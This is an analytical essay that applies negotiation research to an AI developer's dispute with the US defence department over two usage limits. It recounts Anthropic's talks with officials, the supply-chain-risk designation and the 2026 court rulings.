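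Earlier dealings also affect how people negotiate. In *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, people who had done well in a previous exchange opened the next negotiation with different demands from those who had done badly. In a second study, the earlier exchange affected how people carried out the agreement. This matters for a limit that the developer can't monitor, because such a limit depends on the state carrying out the contract in good faith.

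A concession can prompt the other side to ask for more, especially if it is large and sudden. *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies, with 2,311 people, of negotiators whose concessions get smaller each time. The other side takes the smaller concessions as a sign that the negotiator is near his limit, and asks for less.

*Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*, the researchers' own account in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes one of these studies, in which executive students bargained by email over a signing bonus. Every recruiter opened at $20,000 and ended at $23,000. Some raised the offer by $2,000, then $750, then $250, and the others raised it by the full $3,000 at once. Candidates who saw the shrinking increases then asked for $23,650 on average, while those who saw the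 single increase asked for $28,161.

Few people make progressively smaller concessions unprompted. When researchers asked 150 experienced professionals to plan four rounds of price cuts, 40% chose equal cuts and only 6% chose shrinking ones. In another study, buyers bargained with a simulated seller over a $1,500 laptop. Their final offers averaged $975 when the seller's concessions shrank at a moderate pace, $937 when the seller made one huge concession followed by tiny ones, and $909 when the concessions were equal.

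A developer that lists its two red lines on the first day and accepts everything else acts like the recruiters who offered $23,000 at once. An official can reasonably suspect that the company would give up more, since it gave up so much so easily. The developer might do better to accept five demands in the first round, two in the next and one in the last, and then stop. In a supplementary study, describing the final offer as a "bottom line" made the effect stronger.

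However, shrinking concessions work whether or not the limit is real, so an official who knows the tactic has reason to discount them. The researchers also found that negotiators can resist the tactic by keeping in mind the target they set before the talks began. A department that has written "any lawful use" into a memorandum has its target in writing throughout the talks. A state that sets a deadline of a few days also leaves the developer little time for three rounds.

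### When people treat an issue as sacred

In all these experiments, people negotiate over money or points, which they will trade at some price. A protected value, or sacred value, is one its holder refuses to trade for material gain. Negotiators often call something sacred when they would trade it. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) tests when they do this.

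In one study, 212 graduate business students negotiated in pairs over a forest. One student represented a lumber company that had bought the right to cut down four groves, and the other represented a Native American tribe that considered the land sacred. Students who had shown more concern for the environment in an earlier questionnaire represented the tribe. Each pair had to agree on how many groves the company would cut, whether it would cut every tree or only the most valuable ones, and how many educational facilities it would pay for.

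The experiment varied what students wrote before the talks and how likely they thought they were to lose in court if the talks failed. Some students wrote a passionate essay on the principles at stake and any issue they considered critical, while others wrote down how they would approach the negotiation. In pairs with strong alternatives to a deal, each side thought it had only a 25% chance of losing in court. In the other pairs, each side thought it had a 75% chance of losing.

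| | Wrote about principles | Wrote about their approach |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alternatives: talks that failed | 21% | 4% |
| Weak alternatives: talks that failed | 0% | 8% |

When students had strong alternatives to a deal, thinking about principles led to more failed talks and lower joint results. It also made them like their opponents less and find them less credible. When their alternatives were weak, it made no significant difference to any of these. The researchers concluded that people stand on principle when their alternatives are strong enough to let them, and suggested calling issues treated this way "pseudo-sacred".

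Both sides did worse when they failed to reach a deal. Under the scoring rules, a deal to cut two groves selectively and build two educational facilities would have given the company $1.1 million and the tribe −160 points. Going to court with a strong alternative was worth only $1 million to the company and −1,000 points to the tribe. But each cell of the table had only about 25 pairs, so the 21% is roughly five failed negotiations and the 4% is one.

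Both students in a pair always had equally good outside options, so we can't tell from this experiment whose option mattered, as Tenbrunsel and colleagues acknowledged. No pair was in the position of a developer under threat of designation, which has a weak outside option while the state has a strong one. The study is therefore a poor basis for advising a state to worsen a developer's outside option until it stops talking about principles.

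The other problem is that trading may have been the best way to protect the forest. A tribe with a 75% chance of losing all four groves in court would lose three on average, so a deal that gave up two would save one more. With a 25% chance, it would lose only one on average, and the same deal would sacrifice an extra grove. A negotiator who cared only about trees would accept the deal in the first case and refuse it in the second. His values would be the same in both, so accepting the deal wouldn't show that they were only "pseudo-sacred".

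The Pentagon's threat was different because designation would take away Anthropic's customers but would not in itself lead to more surveillance or more autonomous weapons. A developer that cares only about preventing those uses would not further that aim by yielding to such a threat, unless it expects to prevent more harm by staying in business. It would have a better reason to yield if the state would otherwise buy a less reliable model with no limits, since refusing would then increase the risk of the harms it wanted to prevent.

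The students were taking a negotiation class, where reaching a deal is usually the point of the exercise, and no real land was at stake. Tenbrunsel and colleagues expected more failures in real disputes. They found that students with stronger views on the environment behaved like the rest, but suspected that business students were too similar for this to be a good test. People who hold protected values in real political conflicts can be much less willing to trade.

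### From the classroom to a defence contract

The reasoning behind logrolling should apply to a government contract as well as to a holiday, because it requires only that the two sides have different priorities. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. Participants in the factory experiment got €15 whether or not they reached a deal, so they lost little by refusing a stingy seller out of anger. Officials and chief executives have more to be angry about than students do, but they also have more reason to control their tempers, because an official who rejects a working model may disrupt operations that depend on it, and a chief executive who walks out may lose the company.

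The prospect of bargaining with others later makes a bigger difference. In nearly all these experiments, people who gave way didn't have to worry about what someone else would demand the next day. If a state fears setting a precedent, a developer could offer it a perfectly designed package in well-timed steps and still lose the contract.

Publicity also makes it less likely that a developer will succeed by making each concession smaller than the last. This approach works because the other side quietly lowers its ambitions, so a developer is most likely to benefit from it early, before an official has announced his demand to reporters.

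Goodwill is also less useful with a government than with one person. In the experiments, the person who received a concession also decided whether to return it, but in a large department the people who benefit from a developer's flexibility often don't write the contract. The developer needs to make sure that the official who does write it knows what the developer has already given up and has some reason to care.

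## What does accepting the other side's framing gain and cost?

A developer that has already conceded every use it is willing to allow can still make concessions in what it says. Suppose a vegetarian goes to a barbecue at his father-in-law's house. He calls his father-in-law "chef", praises the fire and agrees that the cook decides what goes on the grill. When he is offered steak, he says he has an upset stomach. He avoids eating meat without offending anyone, but his father-in-law will offer him steak again next week.

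A developer can make the same four concessions to a defence ministry that the vegetarian made. It can use the name that officials prefer, praise the armed forces, say that military decisions belong to the government, and blame its refusal on its own product's shortcomings.

Using the name "Department of War" doesn't commit a developer to any position on surveillance. Accepting an official's name for the disputed act is riskier. If the developer agrees to call the analysis of millions of people's records "routine data processing", it will struggle to explain why it won't allow that analysis. Statements about authority and reasons need the most care, because the developer's limit may depend on them.

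### Money and symbolic concessions

The best evidence that words can soften a determined opponent comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed certain compromises. The "moral absolutists" among them, who said they would refuse these compromises whatever the benefit to their people, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

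Each person read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, picked at random. The basic version asked their side to give up something important. Another added a material benefit, such as money. In the third, the other side also gave up something sacred to it, in a way meant to add no practical benefit. These are some of the deals:

| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
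|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years | Israel formally declares that it gives up that same right |

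The money made people who merely disliked the compromise less hostile to it, but it made the absolutists angrier and more willing to support violence against the deal. The symbolic concessions cut the odds of intense anger among the absolutist students by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among the absolutist settlers by about three quarters. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so the absolutists weren't simply responding to a better bargain.

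A price cut might therefore be the wrong way to compensate a state for accepting a limit. If officials treat the government's authority over weapons as a protected value, a discount could insult them, while a sincere acknowledgement of that authority might help. Nobody has tested whether officials see it this way, and an agency that merely prefers full control would probably take the discount.

The symbolic concessions in these deals were also substantial. An Israeli government that renounced a sacred right to the West Bank would be giving up something its supporters cared about deeply. A developer that calls a department by its preferred name gives up nothing comparable, so we can't infer from this experiment that small courtesies work. The closest equivalent might be a company publicly stating that it has no standing to judge military operations when its staff believe it does.

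The deals were hypothetical, and the survey measured anger rather than votes or signatures. Scott Atran wrote for the Library of Social Science (2016) that he and his colleagues had also studied such offers among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *What Sustains Wars*, a later paper from the same line of research, warns that payments and punishments could backfire with the most committed opponents. State threats might likewise harden a developer's position if its leaders really hold a protected value. A replication by a separate group would be more convincing than further work by the same one.

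### Gestures that are cheap for one side

Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, looked for concessions that matter a lot to one side and little to the other. Their best example is the American table tennis team's visit to China in 1971. The Chinese players won match after match, which brought China prestige. Americans thought of table tennis as a basement game and hardly minded losing. Cricket between India and Pakistan couldn't have the same effect, because both countries care about winning.

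Using the other side's preferred name, such as "the People's Republic of China" instead of "red China", is a concession of this kind. Praise can be another. An American official told the researchers that Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister who removed settlers from Gaza, regretted berating the settlers for wasting money and endangering soldiers. Sharon thought he should have called them heroes making one more sacrifice. A developer could similarly praise an official's restraint in accepting a limit instead of declaring victory.

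One side can sometimes keep its wording while the other gets the terms it needs. In the Second World War, the United States had promised its public "unconditional surrender", but the Japanese insisted on preserving their emperor. The Americans kept the phrase and made clear that the emperor could keep his title and liberty. A state might likewise keep a slogan about full control if the contract still contained the developer's limits.

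The Israeli and Palestinian leaders Atran and Axelrod interviewed reacted to the offers much as the public had, except that they treated a symbolic concession only as a condition for serious talks. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, said that an apology was important, "but only as a beginning", because his people had lost houses and land. Similarly, an official who hears a developer praise the armed forces may be more willing to talk, but he will still want to know what the model can do for him.

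A side that badly needs money may still need the right words first. In 1951, Israel was desperately poor but insisted that Germany publicly express contrition before they discussed payments. Konrad Adenauer, the German chancellor, then gave a speech to parliament after serious negotiation over its text. Atran and Axelrod considered it only half-hearted, but it was enough to start a reconciliation.

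An outsider can easily misjudge how much a gesture matters to the people asked to make it. Letting Muslim pupils wear headscarves in public schools would be a small matter for most Americans, but many French people see it as an affront to the equality their republic stands for. Atran and Axelrod concluded that one side can show respect for the other's core values only if doing so doesn't compromise its own. So before conceding anything in words, a developer should check whether its limit would still make sense if those words were true.

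### Arguing from the official's own values

A developer can also defend its limits by appealing to values the official already holds, which psychologists call moral reframing. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, found that people seldom do this unprompted. They asked 93 American liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Of the arguments, 74% appealed to values liberals stress, such as fairness, and only 9% to loyalty, authority or purity, which conservatives stress more. About a third contradicted conservative values. Conservatives who wrote for liberals also relied mostly on their own values.

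In four more experiments, people read an argument for a position their political side usually opposes. The table shows how much more they supported it when the argument was based on their own side's values.

| Position | Reframed argument | Readers | Extra support on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | Uninsured people spread disease | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| High military spending | The military helps poor people overcome inequality | Liberals | 0.52 |
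| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Conservatives | 0.58 |
| English as the official language | It would help immigrants avoid discrimination | Liberals | 0.42 |

The first three rows compare the reframed argument with the usual one, and the last compares it with an unrelated article about neckties. Similarly, an official who values loyalty might listen more readily to "This weapon could kill our own soldiers" than to an argument about the rights of foreigners.

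Later studies found smaller or less consistent effects. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested the method with arguments about the 2016 presidential candidates and found clear evidence for it in one study and mixed results in another. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, suitable arguments moved opinion on nine moral questions by about five points. Conservatives also responded to arguments about fairness and harm, which reframing is supposed to avoid with them. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that Voit and colleagues (2026) presented environmental appeals in terms of conservative values and failed to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.

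The largest test is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which tried the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between parties. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes. Accepting a limit in a defence contract is more like making a donation than answering a survey, so a developer shouldn't expect much from reframing alone. Reframing still takes little effort to try, provided the developer believes the argument.

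### "I can't" and "it isn't worth it"

A buyer who refuses to pay more for a house can say that he can't afford it or that the house isn't worth it. Lee and Ames (2017), in *I can't pay more versus it's not worth more*, compared these two kinds of reason in four studies. Buyers who mentioned their limited means got better counteroffers and more trust than buyers who criticised what was for sale. Sellers took "I can't", but not criticism, as a sign that the buyer had reached his limit.

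The difference shrank when sellers knew little about the value of what they were selling. A defence ministry knows its own operations far better than a developer does, so it is like a well-informed seller, who is less likely to be persuaded by a stranger's criticism.

Follow-up evidence is mixed. In Clark and Thorsteinson's (2020) *Rationales in Salary Negotiations Decrease Counteroffers*, giving a reason lowered the other side's counteroffer, but the kind of reason made no difference. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, recorded 178 spoken negotiations over the price of a house and thought some of their findings supported Lee and Ames. Successful buyers tended to talk about budgets and use words like "unfortunately" and "sorry". But after making an offer, they also tended to compare the house with others, often cheaper ones, which is close to saying it isn't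 worth more. These are only correlations, and successful buyers may differ in other ways.

Heddaya and colleagues also had 230 pairs negotiate by exchanging only numbers. These pairs reached a deal 90% of the time, compared with 97% for pairs who could talk, and the average price was nearly identical. Similarly, careful wording might help a developer save a deal that would otherwise fail, but it might not improve the terms.

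A developer can say "I can't" and point to its model's mistakes, a board resolution or the researchers who would resign. An official may reply that the company can replace its board or staff, but he can't order a model to be accurate.

### Unreliable or wrong?

A developer that refuses to let its model run autonomous weapons can say that the model isn't reliable enough or that the use is wrong. Officials can more easily accept the first reason, because they don't want weapons that hit the wrong people either. It concerns the product, which the developer knows best, and doesn't accuse anyone of bad intentions. The two sides can also agree on a test of reliability.

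A model may pass the test, and the developer would then have to lift its limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mistakes one civilian in 50 for a soldier, and that the developer will lift its limit when the rate falls to one in 1,000. If the error rate halves every six months, the limit lasts a little over two years. If the official points out that human soldiers make the same mistake with one civilian in 200, and the developer can't explain why a machine must do better, the limit lasts one year.

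Reliability is an even weaker reason to refuse mass surveillance. A better model makes fewer false accusations, but it also tracks people better, so the main objection grows stronger as models improve. A developer could say instead that Congress hasn't yet decided whether the government may use AI this way. This argument accepts that elected officials should decide, and the limit would expire when they did. The department could answer that it may already do whatever Congress hasn't forbidden.

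A developer that says "This use is wrong" doesn't have to change its position when the model improves. The official also learns that more testing or a higher price won't change the developer's answer. But he may hear a private company claiming to judge the state, which officials who object to suppliers' limits already fear.

A developer shouldn't assume that a moral refusal always causes resentment, though. A well-known psychology paper reported that people reject "moral rebels", who do the right thing when others don't, but both replications listed in FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* failed.

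The reason a developer gives for a limit also affects other developers. A limit based on one model's mistakes sets a weaker precedent, but it gives them less reason to adopt the same limit. A rival can say that its own model is accurate enough and take the contract, whereas "No company should sell this" applies to the rival too. A developer that expects to act alone has more reason to cite reliability, while one that wants others to join it needs a reason they can share.

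Some developers will object both to the model's unreliability and to the use itself. If they mention only reliability, the state may spend two years and a lot of money getting the model to pass, and then learn that the answer is still no. Officials would reasonably conclude that the reliability objection was a pretext, and trust the developer's other limits less. It would be fairer to say at the start, "The model isn't ready, and when it is, we'll still want to discuss whether it should do this." That sounds less accommodating, but it doesn't lead the state to expect a contract that the developer may never sign.

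### When the words undermine the limit

The other side's claim to authority is the most dangerous part of its framing to accept, because accepting it can remove the reason for the limit. Atran and Axelrod mention the American colonists' dispute with Parliament over taxes. After the colonists resisted the Stamp Act of 1765, Parliament kept insisting on its right to tax them but imposed only moderate duties. John Dickinson, a colonial pamphleteer, warned in 1768 that the small sums hid the danger. If the colonists submitted quietly, they would set a precedent, and Parliament could later charge whatever it liked.

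A developer that writes "The government alone decides how the military uses AI" makes Dickinson's mistake in reverse. It wins its two exceptions this year but accepts a principle that rules them out, and an official can quote the sentence back when the contract comes up for renewal. "The government decides what the military does, and we decide what we sell" is safer because it respects the state's authority over operations without giving up the developer's authority over its own product. Officials who think a supplier's terms already interfere with operations may not be satisfied with it.

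Accepting the other side's framing can also put off people on the developer's own side. In Feinberg and Willer's experiment on same-sex marriage, liberals who read the patriotic argument supported same-sex marriage 0.44 points less than liberals who read the fairness argument. This is weak evidence of a backlash, because the difference was barely significant and neither group differed reliably from a control group of liberals who read about skiing. But employees have more at stake than survey respondents. Researchers who joined a company because it opposed mass surveillance may dislike hearing that its only concern is accuracy, and some critics will call friendly language complicity.

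Atran and Axelrod wondered whether conciliatory words had contributed to the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak and the Iranian president Mohamed Khatami losing support, and suggested that leaders may need to gauge public opinion first. A chief executive could similarly show staff the wording before sending it to officials, and explain which limits remain.

Finally, the other side may not believe the words. Japan repeatedly apologised for its wartime atrocities, but China dismissed the apologies when Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi visited a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the dead. In 2000, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences, but also complained that unelected people controlled its army and courts. A former Iranian diplomat told the researchers that his country's leaders took this as a call for a coup.

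A developer that praises officials in private and criticises them in public invites the same suspicion. Officials could, for example, compare Amodei's deferential emails with his public essay. Atran and Axelrod recommend trying out an apology in private first, so that the two sides can agree on wording both accept. But a developer's private messages may come out in a lawsuit, where officials, staff and customers can all read them, so it should concede in private only what it would be willing to say in front of all three.

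## What happened when Anthropic held two limits and conceded the rest?

On 30 June 2026, court filings made public the private emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering who negotiated for the department, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). The emails and two court rulings show, almost day by day, how the state responded when Anthropic gave way on nearly everything except two uses.

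### Two years under the same limits

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The department's terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and for two years no official treated these limits as a danger. The department's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025, Claude received the highest security approvals for unclassified government work. The $200 million agreement followed in July, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had never identified Anthropic as a possible supply-chain risk before 2 March 2026.

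The Trump administration made the July and August agreements itself, so a change of government can't explain why the limits became unacceptable. Committing early, as Schelling advised, didn't protect Anthropic, because a large customer can reopen old terms whenever it starts a new project.

### What Anthropic offered

The new project was GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The demand for "all lawful uses" arose during talks about the platform in autumn 2025, and would also have covered the department's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

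In his emails, Amodei mostly defended the two limits on technical and legal grounds. He wrote that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allowed things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January, he set out the proposed guardrails in detail, "with tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise. He said Anthropic had based them on its knowledge of its own models and was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations.

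Anthropic's refusal was very accommodating, but the company also had a moral objection that better models alone would not have removed. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In the same month as his deferential email, Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". An official who read both could reasonably have wondered whether a more reliable model would change Anthropic's answer.

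After weeks of silence, Michael wrote in January that he hoped to hear Anthropic's "revised POV", and Amodei repeated his limits. The Next Web reported that Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei had apparently been willing to treat defensive systems differently, which might have answered the objection that missile defences can't wait for a human to approve each target.

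By then Michael had little room to bargain. On 9 January his superior, Hegseth, had issued a memorandum that demanded "any lawful use" in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Michael could accept a limit only if its wording didn't contradict Hegseth.

### The ultimatum

Amodei discussed the argument with the New York Times on 12 February, and reporters quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both negotiators complained about the publicity.

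On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to take Claude without the restrictions.

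The two threats contradict each other as descriptions of Anthropic, but they are compatible as bargaining moves, because a buyer can want a product badly and also want to hurt the seller for withholding it. A designation, however, requires a finding that the supplier is a risk, and a threat to requisition the supplier's product is evidence that officials don't believe it is one. Lin treated the requisition threat as such evidence, which made the designation harder to carry out in her court.

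On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the department the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought that in a narrow set of cases AI could undermine democratic values or was not reliable enough. Both sides had now said publicly that they would not change their positions.

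At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. He gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the boycott by military contractors, and wrote that the decision was final.

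Michael set out the official reasons in a four-page memorandum on the risk, which he finished on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. He gave four reasons: Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted to approve operational decisions, used the talks for publicity, and had questioned how the military used Claude during active operations.

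Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He had also held shares in xAI, a rival, according to reports in the Guardian and ProPublica that The Next Web cited.

### "Very close"

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei. He had gone over Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers. He thanked Amodei for being fast and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language, and he added that he was running out of time. Anthropic received the letter announcing its designation the same day.

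Press accounts of the last drafts describe two remaining gaps. One was the phrase "as appropriate", which the department attached to its promises not to use Claude in the forbidden ways. Because the department would decide what was appropriate, officials could have said truthfully that they had accepted both limits while keeping the power to set them aside.

The other gap was the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. The word "lawful" doesn't close this gap because American law allows some domestic surveillance, as Amodei pointed out to Michael. The day before the designation, Amodei complained that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

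Each gap was only a few words long, so Michael could have been right that the drafts were close even if the two sides still disagreed just as much about what the military could do. Anthropic's final draft may also have contained wording that both could honestly accept. Lin's order does not reproduce the drafts, so the email can't show which side had moved. The email does show that the department's negotiator still wanted a contract with a company he had called an unacceptable threat two days earlier.

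The two sides never signed an agreement. Also on 4 March, the news site The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February. The memo dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement with the department as "safety theater" and accused both OpenAI and the department of lying about them. Lin's order doesn't establish why the talks ended or whether the leak contributed. The leak can't have caused the designation, because Hegseth had signed it the day before, but government lawyers later cited the leak as a reason for distrust.

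### Two disputed episodes

Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain" came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for any exception to a red line. Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations.

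Both descriptions may be accurate. Anthropic saw an exception as a concession because it loosened an absolute ban. But a flat ban is at least predictable for a commander, while having to phone the company during an attack makes one of its employees part of the decision. So by softening its limits, Anthropic may have made them worse on the point the department cared about most. It could instead have let a senior official invoke the exception and report it afterwards. That would have protected Anthropic's limits less, but the military wouldn't have needed a company's permission during a battle.

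In the second episode, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the 3 January 2026 raid on Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic itself put into the record media reports that it had raised concerns about its technology's role.

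Before the February orders, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to how the department had used Claude. Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything the company did to stop the operation. The government's record didn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job.

Michael thought the existing contract clearly permitted this use. If so, Anthropic's executive was questioning something the company had already agreed to, which is risky for a supplier that has promised to leave operations to the military. But Anthropic couldn't see what the department did with Claude, and asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could learn whether anyone had crossed its limits. Without agreed rules, checking on a limit can look like interfering, so a developer in this position should settle in the contract who may ask about past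 uses, whom they may ask, and how soon after an operation.

### Two courts

In her first ruling, on 26 March, Lin suspended the President's order, the boycott and the § 3252 designation until she could decide the case. In the text reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government.

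Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the separate § 4713 exclusion. The judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. After the two decisions, the department could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but other agencies could keep using Claude. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could also use it, except in their work for the Pentagon.

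At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She set aside the § 3252 designation and decided to bar the government permanently from enforcing the measures against the company. Anthropic lost its argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the § 4713 exclusion over Judge Henderson's dissent.

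| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a risk as the statute defines it? | No. § 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary | Yes. Under § 4713, the supplier's motive doesn't matter |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It can't reach a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new one | It shapes every new version through training, and the department needs new versions |
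| Did the department consider milder measures? | Nothing in the record shows that it did | It could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use |
| Was it unlawful to give no advance notice? | Yes. There was no emergency | No. The need for speed allowed it to give notice afterwards |
| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No. It was reacting to a refused contract term |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to on the definition of a risk, because the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower § 3252.

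The two courts disagreed more over the technical evidence. On 17 March, Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic then explained that it could not reach a model running on the department's systems. In a second statement a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from future versions. By the summer, the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

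The government therefore needed a reason to exclude Anthropic but not its rivals. In Lin's court, it argued that it could not trust the company, but she found that it distrusted Anthropic mainly because the company had criticised it. The D.C. Circuit majority relied instead on Anthropic's restrictions, while accepting that the company acted "with noble intentions".

Under the majority's approach, a developer adds to its legal risk by being candid about its narrow red lines, even though a trustworthy supplier ought to be candid. Any developer can train unwanted behaviour into its next model, but one that has announced what its model won't do has given the state written evidence that it might do so. Thayer's group, the America First Policy Institute, would accept this added risk. In its brief supporting the government, it argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical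 technology can be an operational risk without intending any sabotage, as Thayer explained.

Henderson thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its limits, and warned that any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, filed on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's lawyers argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, that he had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with precedent. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full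 court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The court had not ruled when Morse wrote on 20 November. So at the start of December, Anthropic had defeated the wider bans and the first designation, but the second designation still kept it out of the department's supply chain. Appeals could continue for years.

### What it lost and what it kept

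Anthropic began losing government business within hours of the President's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the government's shared AI service, and the agency that manages federal staff blocked Claude. State Department officials told each other to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. By the following week, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems, and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders.

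Anthropic forecast billions in lost revenue for 2026. It also estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Showing serious harm helped Anthropic's case, but the government offered no evidence against these figures.

Much of this harm did not happen, because Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month. By the summer, government lawyers were citing news reports of Anthropic's rising revenue and valuation as evidence that it had not suffered. Lin gave these reports little weight, because they described a company protected by her order. They show that Anthropic could keep growing while it held its limits, but not that it could have done so without a court's help.

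The September ruling brought back some of the pressure. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion doesn't require contractors to stop entirely, but one that uses Claude for one client and a rival model for the Pentagon has to keep the two apart and be able to prove it. Some will decide it isn't worth the trouble.

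Anthropic also gained allies. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists supporters including employees of OpenAI and Google, former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. One brief, from Thayer's group, supported the government. The list is weak evidence of public opinion, and many supporters were defending their own interests. Technology trade associations, for example, told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Still, a company that had demanded a long list of restrictions would probably have struggled to bring retired officers and civil libertarians together.

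The government also stayed interested in Anthropic's models. On 7 April, the company announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing officials at several agencies. Ten days later, Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about working together on it. News outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

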